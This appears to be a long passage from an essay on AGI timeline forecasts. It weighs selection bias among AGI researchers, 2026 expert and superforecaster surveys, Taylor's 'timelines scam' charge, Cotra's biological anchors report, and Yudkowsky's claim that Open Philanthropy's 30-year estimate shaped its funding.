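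### Were the AGI researchers selected or better informed?

AI Impacts thinks AGI researchers are selected for optimism twice, because optimists are more likely to go into AI and, within the field, researchers who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to work on AGI.

Suppose 100 AI researchers estimate, on average, that AGI will arrive in 2050, and that this average is right. The ten most inclined to expect AGI soon leave to work on it, and their average is 20 years earlier than that of the ninety who stay. The ten then average 2032, which is 18 years too early, while the ninety average 2052, which is only 2 years too late. AI Impacts relies on this reasoning about selection when it attributes most of the bias to AGI researchers.

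Selection distorts the public record only if some groups are overrepresented in it. AGI researchers and futurists made 19 of the 41 statements, though they were a small minority of the people who knew something about AI. About 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded were of AI or AGI researchers, and about half of those were of AGI researchers in particular. Averaging these sources would give a date that was too early, by decades if AI Impacts was right about the size of the bias.

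The argument also assumes that people forecast by personal judgement. A forecaster's temperament would matter much less if forecasts came from an explicit procedure that others could check. Later survey answers suggest that AI researchers were mostly using judgement. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that AI researchers' median estimates in 2023 were a 25% chance that AI would outperform people at every task by the early 2030s and a 5% chance that it could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. A machine that is better than people at every task can do AI research, so the second probability should be at least about as high as the first.

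AI Impacts conceded that expertise could explain the gap just as well. AGI researchers had thought more than most about what general intelligence requires, and might have noticed something that a specialist in computer vision had missed. The gap could also come from wishful thinking or the planning fallacy, which is people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take. MIRI's collection doesn't record what each speaker believed before choosing a career, so we can't use it to separate these causes.

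AI Impacts reasoned that selection could account for at most the whole gap, since several causes probably contributed. But the selection bias could be larger than the gap. Expertise might make people expect AGI *later*, because they know how hard the problems are, and selection would then have had to outweigh that effect to produce the gap.

The futurists' predictions are weak evidence against the idea that AGI researchers expect AGI sooner because of their expertise. Most of the futurists presumably had no laboratory results that other people lacked, yet they predicted human-level AI about as early as the AGI researchers did. Enthusiasm for the subject may be enough to produce an early date. But the futurists made only six predictions, and they may have borrowed their dates from AGI researchers.

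Since then, other people's estimates have moved towards those of the AGI researchers. Sarma and colleagues report that the median estimate fell by 13 years, to 2047, between two rounds of a large survey of AI researchers held a year apart. They put the central estimates of prediction markets, and of models based on computing power, in the 2030s. AI researchers have also tended to expect specific advances later than they happened. For example, those surveyed in 2022 expected AI to take longer to write simple Python programs than it did.

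AGI has not arrived, so nobody yet knows which of the four groups came closest. But a reader in 2015 who added two decades to the AGI researchers' median to correct for bias would have moved it from 2033 to about 2053, away from where most later evidence points. AI Impacts had a reasonable argument that the bias existed but much less evidence of its size, and correcting by the wrong amount can make an estimate less accurate than leaving it unchanged.

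### Experts and superforecasters in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) provides newer data for a comparison with informed people who don't work in AI. It covers the eighth wave of a regular survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute surveys superforecasters, members of the public, and an expert panel that includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists.

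It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median estimate of the year was 2050. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

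Those years are conditional on AGI arriving. If there is an 80% chance of AGI this century, and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes at all, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%. The experts' answers imply that the overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. The experts were also predicting what their fellow panellists would agree on, and some may have expected the panel to be slow to recognise AGI.

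The Forecasting Research Institute had already misreported the answers to a question of this type. In its first report, it asked what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each of three scenarios as the best description of AI progress, and presented the answers as the probabilities of those scenarios. The two are different, since forecasters who expect 60% of the panel to choose "slow progress" may be almost certain that it will be the most popular choice. After critics explained the mistake, the institute revised the report and the accompanying post, *Introducing LEAP*. The 2026 AGI question avoids the problem by asking directly for a probability.

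METR estimates the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI model can complete at a given success rate. The institute also asked the panel when a model would reach 80% success on tasks that take an expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

Most superforecasters don't have a career in AI to justify. If selection for optimism still had a large effect on AI experts, the experts should have predicted earlier dates than the superforecasters did, but they predicted slightly later dates on both questions.

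This doesn't refute AI Impacts. The panel's experts include economists and policy researchers, who probably have little in common with the few people trying to build AGI in the 2000s. The three-year difference on AGI is also small compared with the experts' uncertainty. Assuming AGI arrives this century, they gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039 and a 75% chance that it arrives by 2065.

A different choice of experts still gives a very different answer. The forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* were mostly junior AI professionals. Half of them expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% by 2040. This is a harder target than the panel's AGI, because it seems to include physical work, yet they expected it about two decades sooner. Self-selection could explain much of this gap, since people who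 volunteer to forecast AI progress may be unusually impressed by it. It could also affect which superforecasters agree to answer questions about AI every month.

The superforecasters and the experts may now agree so closely because public evidence has improved. When there is little evidence about AGI, estimates depend heavily on temperament, and people who choose a field for its promise will differ from everyone else. As public evidence accumulates, temperament should matter less. The superforecasters seem to have been catching up with the experts. The institute asked the same people, nine months apart, to rate AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards rank at 7 and electricity at 8. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, while the public's barely changed.

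The evidence does not strongly favour the forecasting record of either AI researchers or superforecasters. Todd found that AI researchers had predicted recent AI progress better than superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on 38 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, which came from a 2022 tournament and had known answers by mid-2025. It is unknown whether people who forecast well over three years also do so over thirty.

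### Events since the spring survey

Progress soon outpaced the panel's shorter-range forecasts. At the start of the survey, the best model could do tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. Experts and superforecasters expected that length to reach about 3.5 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

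Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November METR had found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks leading models could manage was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This doesn't settle the panel's question, because METR's headline lengths are normally for 50% success, and lengths for 80% success are much shorter. But if the 80% figure grew at the same rate from early May, it passed eight hours around the start of October 2026. The milestone has therefore probably arrived about two years before the superforecasters' median date and four years before the experts'. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure, so the exact date may be hard to establish.

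An AI that passes this milestone is not yet AGI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives several reasons. The human times are closer to those of a new hire or remote contractor than to those of an employee who knows the job well. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear measures of success, which much ordinary work lacks. Faisal adds that the models still do worse than people when the work needs judgement.

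The panel's median years for AGI, 2047 and 2050, could still be right. They still reflect what the panel thought in the spring, since the Forecasting Research Institute's next two reports, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, cover risks and benefits. But forecasters who expected a nearby milestone years later than it happened should probably move their more distant dates earlier too. Their error is the opposite of the one AI Impacts worried about, and it was larger among people with careers in the field.

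### Safety researchers and everyone else

AI safety researchers become more important if AGI is near, so their answers about timelines should be considered separately. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, and asked whether it was "too far away to be worth worrying about". Overall, 42% agreed.

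On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.86, people in industry 2.93 and academics 3.18. Safety researchers were also the most likely to think that existing machine-learning methods could produce AGI, averaging 3.57, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry.

Probably only seven safety researchers answered, because their averages on all nine of Field's statements are multiples of one seventh (1.86 is 13/7, for instance). Even so, the 1.32-point gap between them and the academics is unlikely to be due to chance. It is about two and a half times its standard error, if the safety researchers' answers varied as much as everyone else's. The gap between industry and academia is small enough to be due to chance.

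Seven people may not be representative of their profession. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one Cambridge fellowship, which also funded Field's work. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed responded, and those already interested in safety may have been more willing to respond.

The question also combines a forecast with a judgement about what deserves worry. Somebody can expect AGI in 2070 and still think it worth worrying about now, or expect it in 2032 and think it harmless. The safety researchers' low average therefore shows that they reject a common reason for not doing their job, but not that they expect AGI especially soon. People in any profession would probably answer similarly, since few people become flood engineers if they think floods are too rare to matter.

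Field found that the experts least worried about catastrophe knew the least about safety research, and suggested that unfamiliarity might explain some of their scepticism. But they could equally be unfamiliar with the research because people who aren't worried have little reason to read about safety.

Field also asked when we *should* build AGI, and most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". If they believe AGI is close, they believe something they wish were false. They could still welcome the belief for what it implies about their work, as with Harbour's frightening but flattering date of 2029. A critic who accuses them of wishful thinking therefore has to say what the researchers are wishing for.

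### The charge that short timelines were a scam

In her 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam", former MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor argued that social and financial pressures systematically made people expect AGI too soon, and that the public was falling for a lie. As a sign of its scale, she cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years.

Her main explanation was financial. The head of a large project has to claim it is worth its cost, and an AI project is worth more if AI is achievable soon. Her example was the Human Brain Project, whose founder, Henry Markram, predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. The European Union put €1.3 billion into it, and by 2013 many people already considered it a failure.

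Fear of rivals can also increase funding. Taylor compared talk of an AI race to the "missile gap", the false belief in a Soviet lead that helped the US Air Force argue for more nuclear weapons. Her precedent from AI was the Fifth Generation project, which the Japanese government began in 1982 and which cost about $400 million without achieving its aims. She had heard similar reasoning from people worried about AI risk. They feared that somebody careless would build AGI soon, and concluded that careful people had to build it first and discuss their strategy in private.

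When researchers who expect AGI sooner than others do keep their reasons secret, nobody else can check their reasoning. For example, an organisation might announce that AGI is three years away but refuse to explain why, in case the explanation helps somebody build it. Outsiders then have to take the organisation's word, which is hard to do if it gains from being believed.

Taylor also thought the field punished its critics. When the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, was poor at reasoning, some researchers told him to propose an alternative or stop complaining. She argued that if nobody may criticise one route to AGI without offering another, the public will hear only about routes to AGI. This was her weakest evidence. Zachary Lipton, one of the researchers she quoted, replied that she had taken him slightly out of context and that he was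 more sceptical of near-term AGI than Marcus was. Another, Yann LeCun, had often told the public that truly intelligent machines were very far off. Taylor added a note saying she wasn't accusing these people of promoting short timelines, only of following rules that protected them.

### The replies to Taylor

The blogger Scott Alexander objected that Taylor could have written an equally persuasive essay alleging a bias towards *long* timelines, which is the usual objection to general arguments about motive. Taylor answered that a court doesn't refuse to hear one side's case because the other side could also make one. She also doubted that she could write the opposite essay without lying.

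Other commenters suggested reasons for AI researchers to favour long timelines. AI had been through several "winters", when disappointed funders withdrew, and researchers who remembered them had good reason to sound cautious. Within the field, long timelines seemed more scientific than short ones, which looked like hype. One commenter said that Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Rodney Brooks, four of the best-known names in AI, had all said AGI was far away. Another noted that the most comfortable position for AI researchers was that AGI was unrealistic but narrower AI would transform the economy, because this made their work sound important without requiring them to think about the dangers.

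Taylor was right that some pressures favoured early dates, but she hadn't shown that they outweighed the other pressures. Alexander proposed testing this by asking AI researchers which opinions they would feel uncomfortable expressing, which is a better test than collecting examples. If most said they would be embarrassed to predict AGI within ten years, public statements would probably understate how many expected it that soon.

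Alexander also objected to using words such as "scam" and "lie" for what he called honest reporting of unconsciously biased reasoning. Taylor replied that she didn't know how aware Bernie Madoff, who ran a vast investment fraud, was that he was deceiving people, and that a pyramid scheme works the same way whether or not its operator is aware of the deception. She had a point about the effects, but people use "scam" to mean deliberate deception. Inconsistent statements can expose that but seldom expose self-deception, so an accuser who uses one word for both won't know what evidence to look for. One reader added that such words made them suspicious of the accuser instead.

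Some commenters thought it could be legitimate to keep reasoning private. A physicist in the 1930s who saw how to build a nuclear bomb would have been right to keep quiet, and even a general remark that such bombs were possible could have helped somebody build one. As a compromise, one commenter suggested that a forecaster could publish a full probability distribution and say roughly how much of it rested on reasons that had to stay private. Harbour might say that 70% of its confidence came from public trends and 30% from results it couldn't share. Outsiders still couldn't check the 30%, but they would know how much they were taking on trust.

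### What the next six years did to the argument

About six years after the essay appeared, one commenter admitted to having been far too sceptical about AI's practical and economic effects. The commenter thought the boosters had been directionally right in 2019, whatever their incentives, because most people were badly underrating AI, but still thought that some boosters had argued badly and that "AGI" may have been the wrong name for what they saw coming. Another reader said that the people Taylor had considered deluded now looked very accurate.

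Neither comment shows that Taylor was wrong about the incentives. The executives may have predicted AGI within ten years largely because doing so was good for business, and their deadline of 2029 hasn't passed. But she said she would have written a very different essay, or none, if she had thought the technical arguments for early AGI had merit. Her conclusion that people were being misled therefore depended on a technical judgement as well as on the incentives, and she left that judgement mostly to Marcus.

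If an executive would predict AGI within ten years whatever the evidence, the prediction is worthless as evidence. A listener who realises this should believe what they would have believed had the executive said nothing. They shouldn't move to a later date, because someone who always says "soon" will also say it when it is true. Taylor accepted this when a critic raised it, and denied having argued that because business was wrong, the opposite was right. Readers who took her essay as a reason to expect AGI late made that mistake on their own.

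## Open Philanthropy and its 30-year estimate

Jessica Taylor thought that people expected AGI too soon because they had an incentive to. Open Philanthropy has faced the opposite accusation. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, was for years the largest funder of AI safety work. Most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It supported university groups and independent institutes, and employed researchers to estimate when advanced AI would arrive.

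In December 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that Open Philanthropy had settled on an AI timeline of about 30 years for bad reasons, and that this belief had then controlled its funding. He invited insiders to prove him wrong, and several tried.

The date came from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra says that when she wrote the report, her median estimate for "transformative AI" was about 2050, with a roughly 15% chance by 2036. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

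### How the report reached 2050

People call the report "biological anchors" because it uses biology to guess how much computation it would take to train such an AI. It assumes that somebody will build transformative AI once they can afford the computation. The arrival date is then the first year *t* in which

*A*(*t*) ≥ *R* / *k*(*t*),

where *R* is the number of operations that training would take with the methods of 2020, *k*(*t*) is the factor by which better methods have reduced that number since, and *A*(*t*) is the number of operations in the largest training run that anyone can afford.

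Nobody has trained a transformative AI, so *R* has to be estimated by comparison. Cotra used six comparisons. One is the computation a human brain does while growing up, and another is the computation done by every animal brain in the history of evolution. Three more are estimates of the computation needed to train a neural network roughly as powerful as a human brain. These depend on the network's *horizon*, which is how long it has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. A network that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, while one that learns to run a company might have to keep computing for months before each piece of feedback.

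The median requirement for each comparison is given in extracts from the report in the LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's post. The last column of the table is for an invented example, explained below.

| Anchor | Basis of the comparison | Operations needed with 2020 methods | Years to reach it in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain growing up | 10²⁸ | 9 |
| Short horizon | Brain-like network, feedback in seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 15 |
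| Genome | Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 20 |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, feedback in hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 22 |
| Long horizon | Brain-like network, feedback in months or years | 10³⁸ | 29 |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 35 |

Cotra next estimated how fast better methods would reduce the computation required. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 model had halved about every 16 months. For transformative AI, she assumed a slower halving time of two to three and a half years and limited the total reduction. Over twenty years, halving every 16 months reduces a requirement about 300 times further than halving every three years does. Her cautious assumptions made the estimated date later, though they are defensible because engineers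 improve fastest at tasks they can already do and measure.

The amount of computation developers can afford grows as chips get cheaper and developers spend more, until the size of the world economy limits their spending. Cotra expected a billion-dollar training run by 2025. She weighted each anchor and combined the results into one probability distribution.

The choice of anchor makes a large difference to the estimated date. Suppose the biggest training run starts at 3 × 10²³ operations, about what OpenAI's GPT-3 took in 2020, and that cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better methods are together worth an invented half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of ten every two years. Developers would reach the short-horizon requirement, which is 7.5 orders of magnitude away, in about 15 years, the medium-horizon one in 22 and the long-horizon one in 29. Counting from 2020, the dates are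 2035, 2042 and 2049, and they differ only because of a guess about how long a network has to wait for feedback. Raising the rate to 0.7 orders of magnitude a year would also move the medium-horizon date from 2042 to about 2036.

### One spreadsheet, two dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, who went on to lead the AI Futures Project, thought Cotra's framework was the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines. He compared it to the models climate scientists use and thought everyone's forecast should be a variation on it. He changed each input in her spreadsheet to what he thought was more accurate, and remembers getting a median of about 2030.

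Two people who both admired the procedure used it and reached estimates 20 years apart, even though an explicit procedure is supposed to limit the influence of a forecaster's temperament. A critic in the LessWrong thread asked why Kokotajlo didn't admit that he had started from an intuition and looked for inputs to match, if the same method could produce either date. Kokotajlo replied that he thought playing with the model had changed his intuitions, rather than the other way round, but that it was hard to be sure. He agreed that people generally fit models to their intuitions, and said that his own intuitions still played a central role.

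This freedom leaves plenty of room for motivated reasoning. A forecaster who finds 2050 sensible and 2033 alarming will probably recheck the inputs when the answer is 2033 and stop when it is 2050. Linch Zhang's consultant showed a similar bias, with every choice leaning slightly towards the client's device. But a fair-minded forecaster also has to choose a horizon, and no data existed in 2020 that could settle the choice. The spreadsheet would look the same whether its author wanted a late date or honestly believed that a network would need long-horizon training. Cotra did publish hers, so a critic could identify an input that seemed wrong and work out how many years it shifted the estimate.

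Yudkowsky thought nobody should have used the method. In a critique published in December 2021, he told Cotra that neither of them knew the date and that her premises were clearly false. He added that if she insisted on knowing which way she was wrong, her timelines were too long.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who had worked at a Berkeley centre funded by Open Philanthropy, defended the approach as flawed but better than any other that people had tried for predicting timelines. He worried about its assumption, which rested on an eight-page document, that the gap between what nature builds and what engineers build is about the same size in different fields. But he argued that a forecaster who starts with almost no information can reasonably change their estimate a lot on weak evidence. Another commenter disagreed, saying that people can invent a far-fetched argument for any date, so one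 for 2050 is little evidence for that date. Shah replied that he thought the framework had a moderate chance of being broadly right, which would make it much better than far-fetched.

### What Yudkowsky alleged

Yudkowsky said that Open Philanthropy's median estimate was about 30 years as late as 2020, and that its leaders who disagreed with Cotra mostly expected AI even later. He said the foundation put the chance of AI ruining humanity at 10% or less, which he considered far too low. He thought these beliefs controlled its grants and that the foundation promoted them at the expense of better ones. He recalled its staff telling him in person that MIRI should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly these views, and should address those views when making its case.

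Yudkowsky was alleging motivated reasoning, not lying. When Owen Cotton-Barratt described the foundation's reports as earnest attempts to find the truth and expose the reasoning to criticism, Yudkowsky agreed that the people were earnest. But he thought they had ended up with estimates that were "ultimately self-serving", because they hadn't realised how hard it is to keep one's beliefs from drifting towards what pleases funders and friends.

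Insiders largely accepted his account of the number. Shah, who had some non-public knowledge of the foundation, agreed that a median of about 30 years fairly described its view around 2020. Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw its work on AI risk, expected transformative AI later than Cotra did. In *Where AI forecasting stands today*, on Cold Takes, he gave it more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100.

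Yudkowsky had included Oxford's effective altruists in the charge, but he seems to have been wrong about them. In 2017, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked colleagues to draw their probability distributions for AGI without seeing one another's. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Dated, individual records like these make such disputes easier to settle. Three years before Cotra wrote her report, well-informed people close to Open Philanthropy expected AGI much earlier than she later estimated, but they didn't decide how the foundation spent its money.

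### Did the estimate control the money?

Yudkowsky wanted proof that, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people with shorter timelines had controlled substantial funding or the foundation had put its reputation behind their view. He wouldn't count internal debates, invitations to dissenters, or public remarks that AI might come sooner.

The best evidence against him is a long statement of the foundation's views on advanced AI, which Karnofsky published in 2016. He wrote that he put the chance of such AI within 20 years above 10%, and that this belief was important to giving the cause as high a priority as the foundation planned to. This was a daring thing for a funder to say at the time. In the first post of her Substack, Helen Toner recalls an 8,500-word post from that year, almost certainly this one, justifying the 10%. The foundation seems to have acted on the belief. Dewey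 (2017), its programme officer for AI risk, said in a talk that the area was taking up a lot of senior staff time.

A commenter whom Shah calls Buck cited the 2016 statement and said he believed that most of the foundation's AI safety money went to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risks than its typical estimates, because staff thought they could do more good in those cases. He thought a funder that simply did whatever was best if AI was more than 30 years away would have made very different grants. Karnofsky gave a similar account. Between 2016 and 2022 he spent a lot of time asking what the foundation should do if it had ten, five or three years left. He compared himself to a trader, who can decide well whether to buy a share and how to limit the risk without a precise forecast of its price.

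This is fairly strong evidence against the claim that Open Philanthropy chose its grants to suit a date 30 years away. But it is mostly testimony from people who were involved or knew those who were, and Buck acknowledged that he had backed up only some of his claims. A list of grants, with the reasons staff wrote down at the time, would be better evidence.

The 2016 statement also partly supports Yudkowsky. If a 10% chance of AI within 20 years raised the priority of the cause, a 50% chance would presumably have raised it further. The estimate could therefore have limited how much the foundation spent and how strongly it warned people, even if every grant was aimed at short timelines. Yudkowsky compared the foundation to a passenger in an expensive suit on a sinking ship. While others shout to get to the lifeboats, the passenger announces that his analysis gives a 10% chance of the ship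 sinking as early as next week. Buck replied that, for the comparison to fit, the passenger would also have to be one of the main people preparing for the ship to sink sooner.

Karnofsky doubted that greater urgency would have produced better decisions. He recalled that many people with the shortest timelines wanted more money for alignment research and less effort on policy, and that some wanted the foundation to fund almost anything that could plausibly absorb money. He was glad the foundation hadn't, and said he would feel the same if AGI were a year away. The two men therefore disagree about whether Open Philanthropy thought time was short, and also about what a funder should do when it is.

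### How a funder shapes what grantees say

A funder selects applicants who agree with it, tempts others to skew their estimates towards its view, and decides which questions people are paid to study. Applicants may also adopt its view simply because they think it is well informed. Yudkowsky thought that selection and an implicit awareness of who was paying both had an effect, but he did not estimate how much each contributed.

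Shah remembered staff trying to prevent this. While at the Berkeley centre, he asked someone from Open Philanthropy for their opinion, and they refused to give it because they didn't want grantees tailoring their beliefs to the funder's. Shah found this frustrating and argued that he and his colleagues were far too opinionated to copy anyone. Yudkowsky, however, remembered staff explaining which premises MIRI should address. Both memories may be accurate, since different staff could have behaved differently. Once the foundation had published Cotra's report, staff could achieve less by withholding their opinions, because any applicant could look up the answer.

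Shah accepted that some communities deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy, but guessed that they did so more because they respected its thinking than because of its money. He compared this to the deference Yudkowsky receives from his followers. Yudkowsky doesn't have a foundation's budget, so reputation alone can evidently produce a lot of agreement, though money may also contribute.

Shah's own views show how hard it is to tell. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), he guessed there was about a 90% chance that AI would not wipe out humanity even without extra help from people worried about the long-term future. His estimate of the danger was close to the one he later attributed to his former funder. He gave it a year before Cotra's report, and before the foundation published Joe Carlsmith's report putting the risk at about 5%, so he can't have copied it from either. He might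 have absorbed it from people in the same circles, or reached it independently and seemed a better prospect for funding because of it.

Sealed records could separate these explanations. Suppose 100 applicants give a third party their private estimates before a grant round and again two years later, and half of them win grants. If the winners started with a median of 2050 and the others with 2035, the funder selected people who agreed with it. If both groups started at 2040 and only the winners moved to 2050, something about receiving the grant changed their minds. If the winners' sealed estimates stayed at 2040 while their published ones moved to 2050, they were misreporting their views to please the funder.

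The thread did contain one rough test. Yudkowsky said that a funder could hire a group of superforecasters and be told that AI had a 1% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached gold-medal standard that year. A commenter checked the tournament he seemed to mean, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and found that the superforecasters had given at least 5%. Open Philanthropy hadn't funded the tournament, but it recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later research two months after the tournament ended.

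More importantly, the superforecasters' error counted against Yudkowsky's theory. They expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030, whereas Cotra's report had predicted a billion dollars by 2025. Forecasters who wanted to please Open Philanthropy should have expected faster progress. Yudkowsky suggested that they might have sensed a demand for safe disagreement, in the direction of later dates and lower risks. One could as easily argue that they would exaggerate the dangers to please a funder that spent heavily on reducing them. Yudkowsky conceded that he should move somewhat towards the simpler explanation that the superforecasters had honestly made a terrible forecast.

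Yudkowsky had a better example in an essay contest that Open Philanthropy ran in 2023 for challenges to its views on AI. According to him, all the prize money went to essays arguing for later dates and lower risk. In the comments on *Announcing the winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI* contest, an organiser confirmed that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the foundation was, and thought this unsurprising because the contest sought challenges. But an essay arguing that the foundation was too relaxed would also have challenged its views. Whether the result reveals a bias depends on how many good essays of that kind people submitted. The result also came after ChatGPT's release, so it falls outside the period Yudkowsky had set for his critics.

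### Short timelines in private

Comparing what an organisation tells different audiences can reveal concealment, and some evidence suggests it here. A LessWrong commenter recalled a private talk in 2018, hosted by about two people who were close collaborators of Open Philanthropy or senior advisers on AI. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important to get involved in but not that it was dangerous. The commenter thought this secrecy significantly affected what the foundation believed and what it signalled to others.

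William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, had a similar impression of the period. In 2017 some leading safety researchers had begun arguing for five-year timelines, and close advisers to people at the foundation expected AGI in 10 to 20 years. He thought people around the foundation generally had shorter timelines than Cotra's report. The foundation may not have had a single view to conceal. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked there, made that point in *lukeprog's quick takes*, in reply to a related complaint about how effective altruists describe the risk from AI.

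If the account of the 2018 talk is accurate, outsiders were seeing later dates than some influential advisers privately took seriously. Taylor had complained that people with short timelines kept their reasons secret. Here the advisers kept the timelines secret too, so a reader of the public record would have underestimated how many people held them. The secrecy is a good reason to criticise the advisers, but it weakens the case for motivated reasoning, because someone who hides a belief in short timelines hasn't talked themselves out of it. The evidence is one unnamed person's memory of a confidential event. Another commenter wished that people in this position would publish a hash of their beliefs, which is a short code computed from a text. The hash reveals nothing at the time, but lets the writer prove years later that the text already existed.

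Concern for reputation may have affected grants more directly. One commenter had heard that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks and that the foundation feared losing credibility by associating with it. The same commenter said that the foundation, in its published report on a grant to MIRI, gave a range of $0.5 million to $1.5 million and explained that it chose the lowest figure because of the signal it would send. This supports Yudkowsky's general suspicion that the foundation cared what respectable people thought, but it doesn't show whether that concern affected anyone's timeline.

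### How the estimates responded to news

Cotra soon accepted evidence for an earlier date, which an organisation that found a late date convenient should have resisted. In 2022, before ChatGPT, she raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from about 15% to about 35% and brought her median forward by about a decade. She later wrote that her timelines had become substantially shorter again. Karnofsky now thinks transformative AI is more likely than not by about 2031, though he once put the probability by that date well below 50%.

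These revisions are evidence against a strong attachment to 2050, but friends could still have influenced them. When Cotra explained her 2022 update, she noted that very short timelines had become much more common on LessWrong and in parts of the machine-learning community. Following either the evidence or the mood of colleagues would have led someone to an earlier date that year. Yudkowsky could add that, as far as he could tell, his critique of her method had no effect on the foundation.

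Open Philanthropy also published a report that implied earlier dates, two months after ChatGPT came out. In it, Tom Davidson, another of the foundation's researchers, studied how AI might speed up its own development, an effect that Shah considered the main omission from Cotra's model. Shah doubted that the foundation had held the report back until short timelines became respectable. He thought two months was far too short for a dysfunctional organisation to notice the change in opinion, revise its strategy, polish a report and get it through the communications department. An engineer on the project confirmed that the basic argument existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021.

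The engineer's evidence shows that ChatGPT didn't inspire the report, and that the foundation was paying for research into faster timelines while Yudkowsky believed it was committed to slow ones. But the engineer also said that an almost final version was ready well before ChatGPT. That undermines Shah's argument, because even a slow organisation can decide within two months to release a finished report. Shah attributed the delay to the long round of expert review that the foundation's big reports usually went through before publication. Dated correspondence with the reviewers would show whether this report went through one.

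### Who would have wanted a late date?

A critic who accuses Open Philanthropy of motivated reasoning has to say which agenda a median of 2050 served. A late date suits a foundation that also gives to global health and farm animal welfare, because it makes a broad range of causes look reasonable. It also favours long-term investments such as doctoral scholarships, and it would have sounded less eccentric than an earlier date to the professors whose cooperation the foundation wanted.

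The staff who worked on AI had the opposite interest. Karnofsky's case for making AI a high priority depended on a fair chance that it would arrive within 20 years, and a higher chance would have justified a larger budget. The friends whose approval Yudkowsky thought mattered also seem to have leaned towards earlier dates. In the 2016 statement, Karnofsky named Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt as his main technical advisers, called them close friends, and warned of the risks of relying too heavily on their thinking. Amodei and Olah later helped found Anthropic.

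Perhaps the most convenient estimate was in between, with enough chance of early AI to justify the programme and a median late enough to sound respectable. Cotra's figures fit that description, and her 15% by 2036 agreed with what Karnofsky had said four years earlier. An in-house report that confirms the director's published opinion deserves a careful look. But the theory that convenience shaped the estimate is itself suspect, because it could explain very different results. A critic could have attributed a median of 2035 to the AI team wanting a bigger budget, or one of 2080 to the foundation wanting to keep its other programmes.

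It is more informative to compare Cotra with the superforecasters, who had no such interests and forecast far lower spending on AI than she did. If people with nothing at stake made a larger error in the same direction, the foundation's interests need not explain much of its error. Ord's colleagues did expect AGI sooner, so anyone who asked them could have heard an earlier estimate. But they were a small group who had chosen to study the dangers of AI, and self-selection could explain at least part of the difference.

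### The accuser's own stake

Yudkowsky had reasons to find the charge attractive. His institute, MIRI, had sought money from Open Philanthropy and received less than it might have. If bad beliefs controlled the funding, MIRI's limited support reflected badly on the funder rather than MIRI. He had also spent years warning that AI would be disastrous, and a large foundation with a reassuring number was a rival for people's attention. These reasons don't make him wrong, and to his credit, he said openly that MIRI had dealt with the foundation over funding and asked for contrary evidence before writing the full critique.

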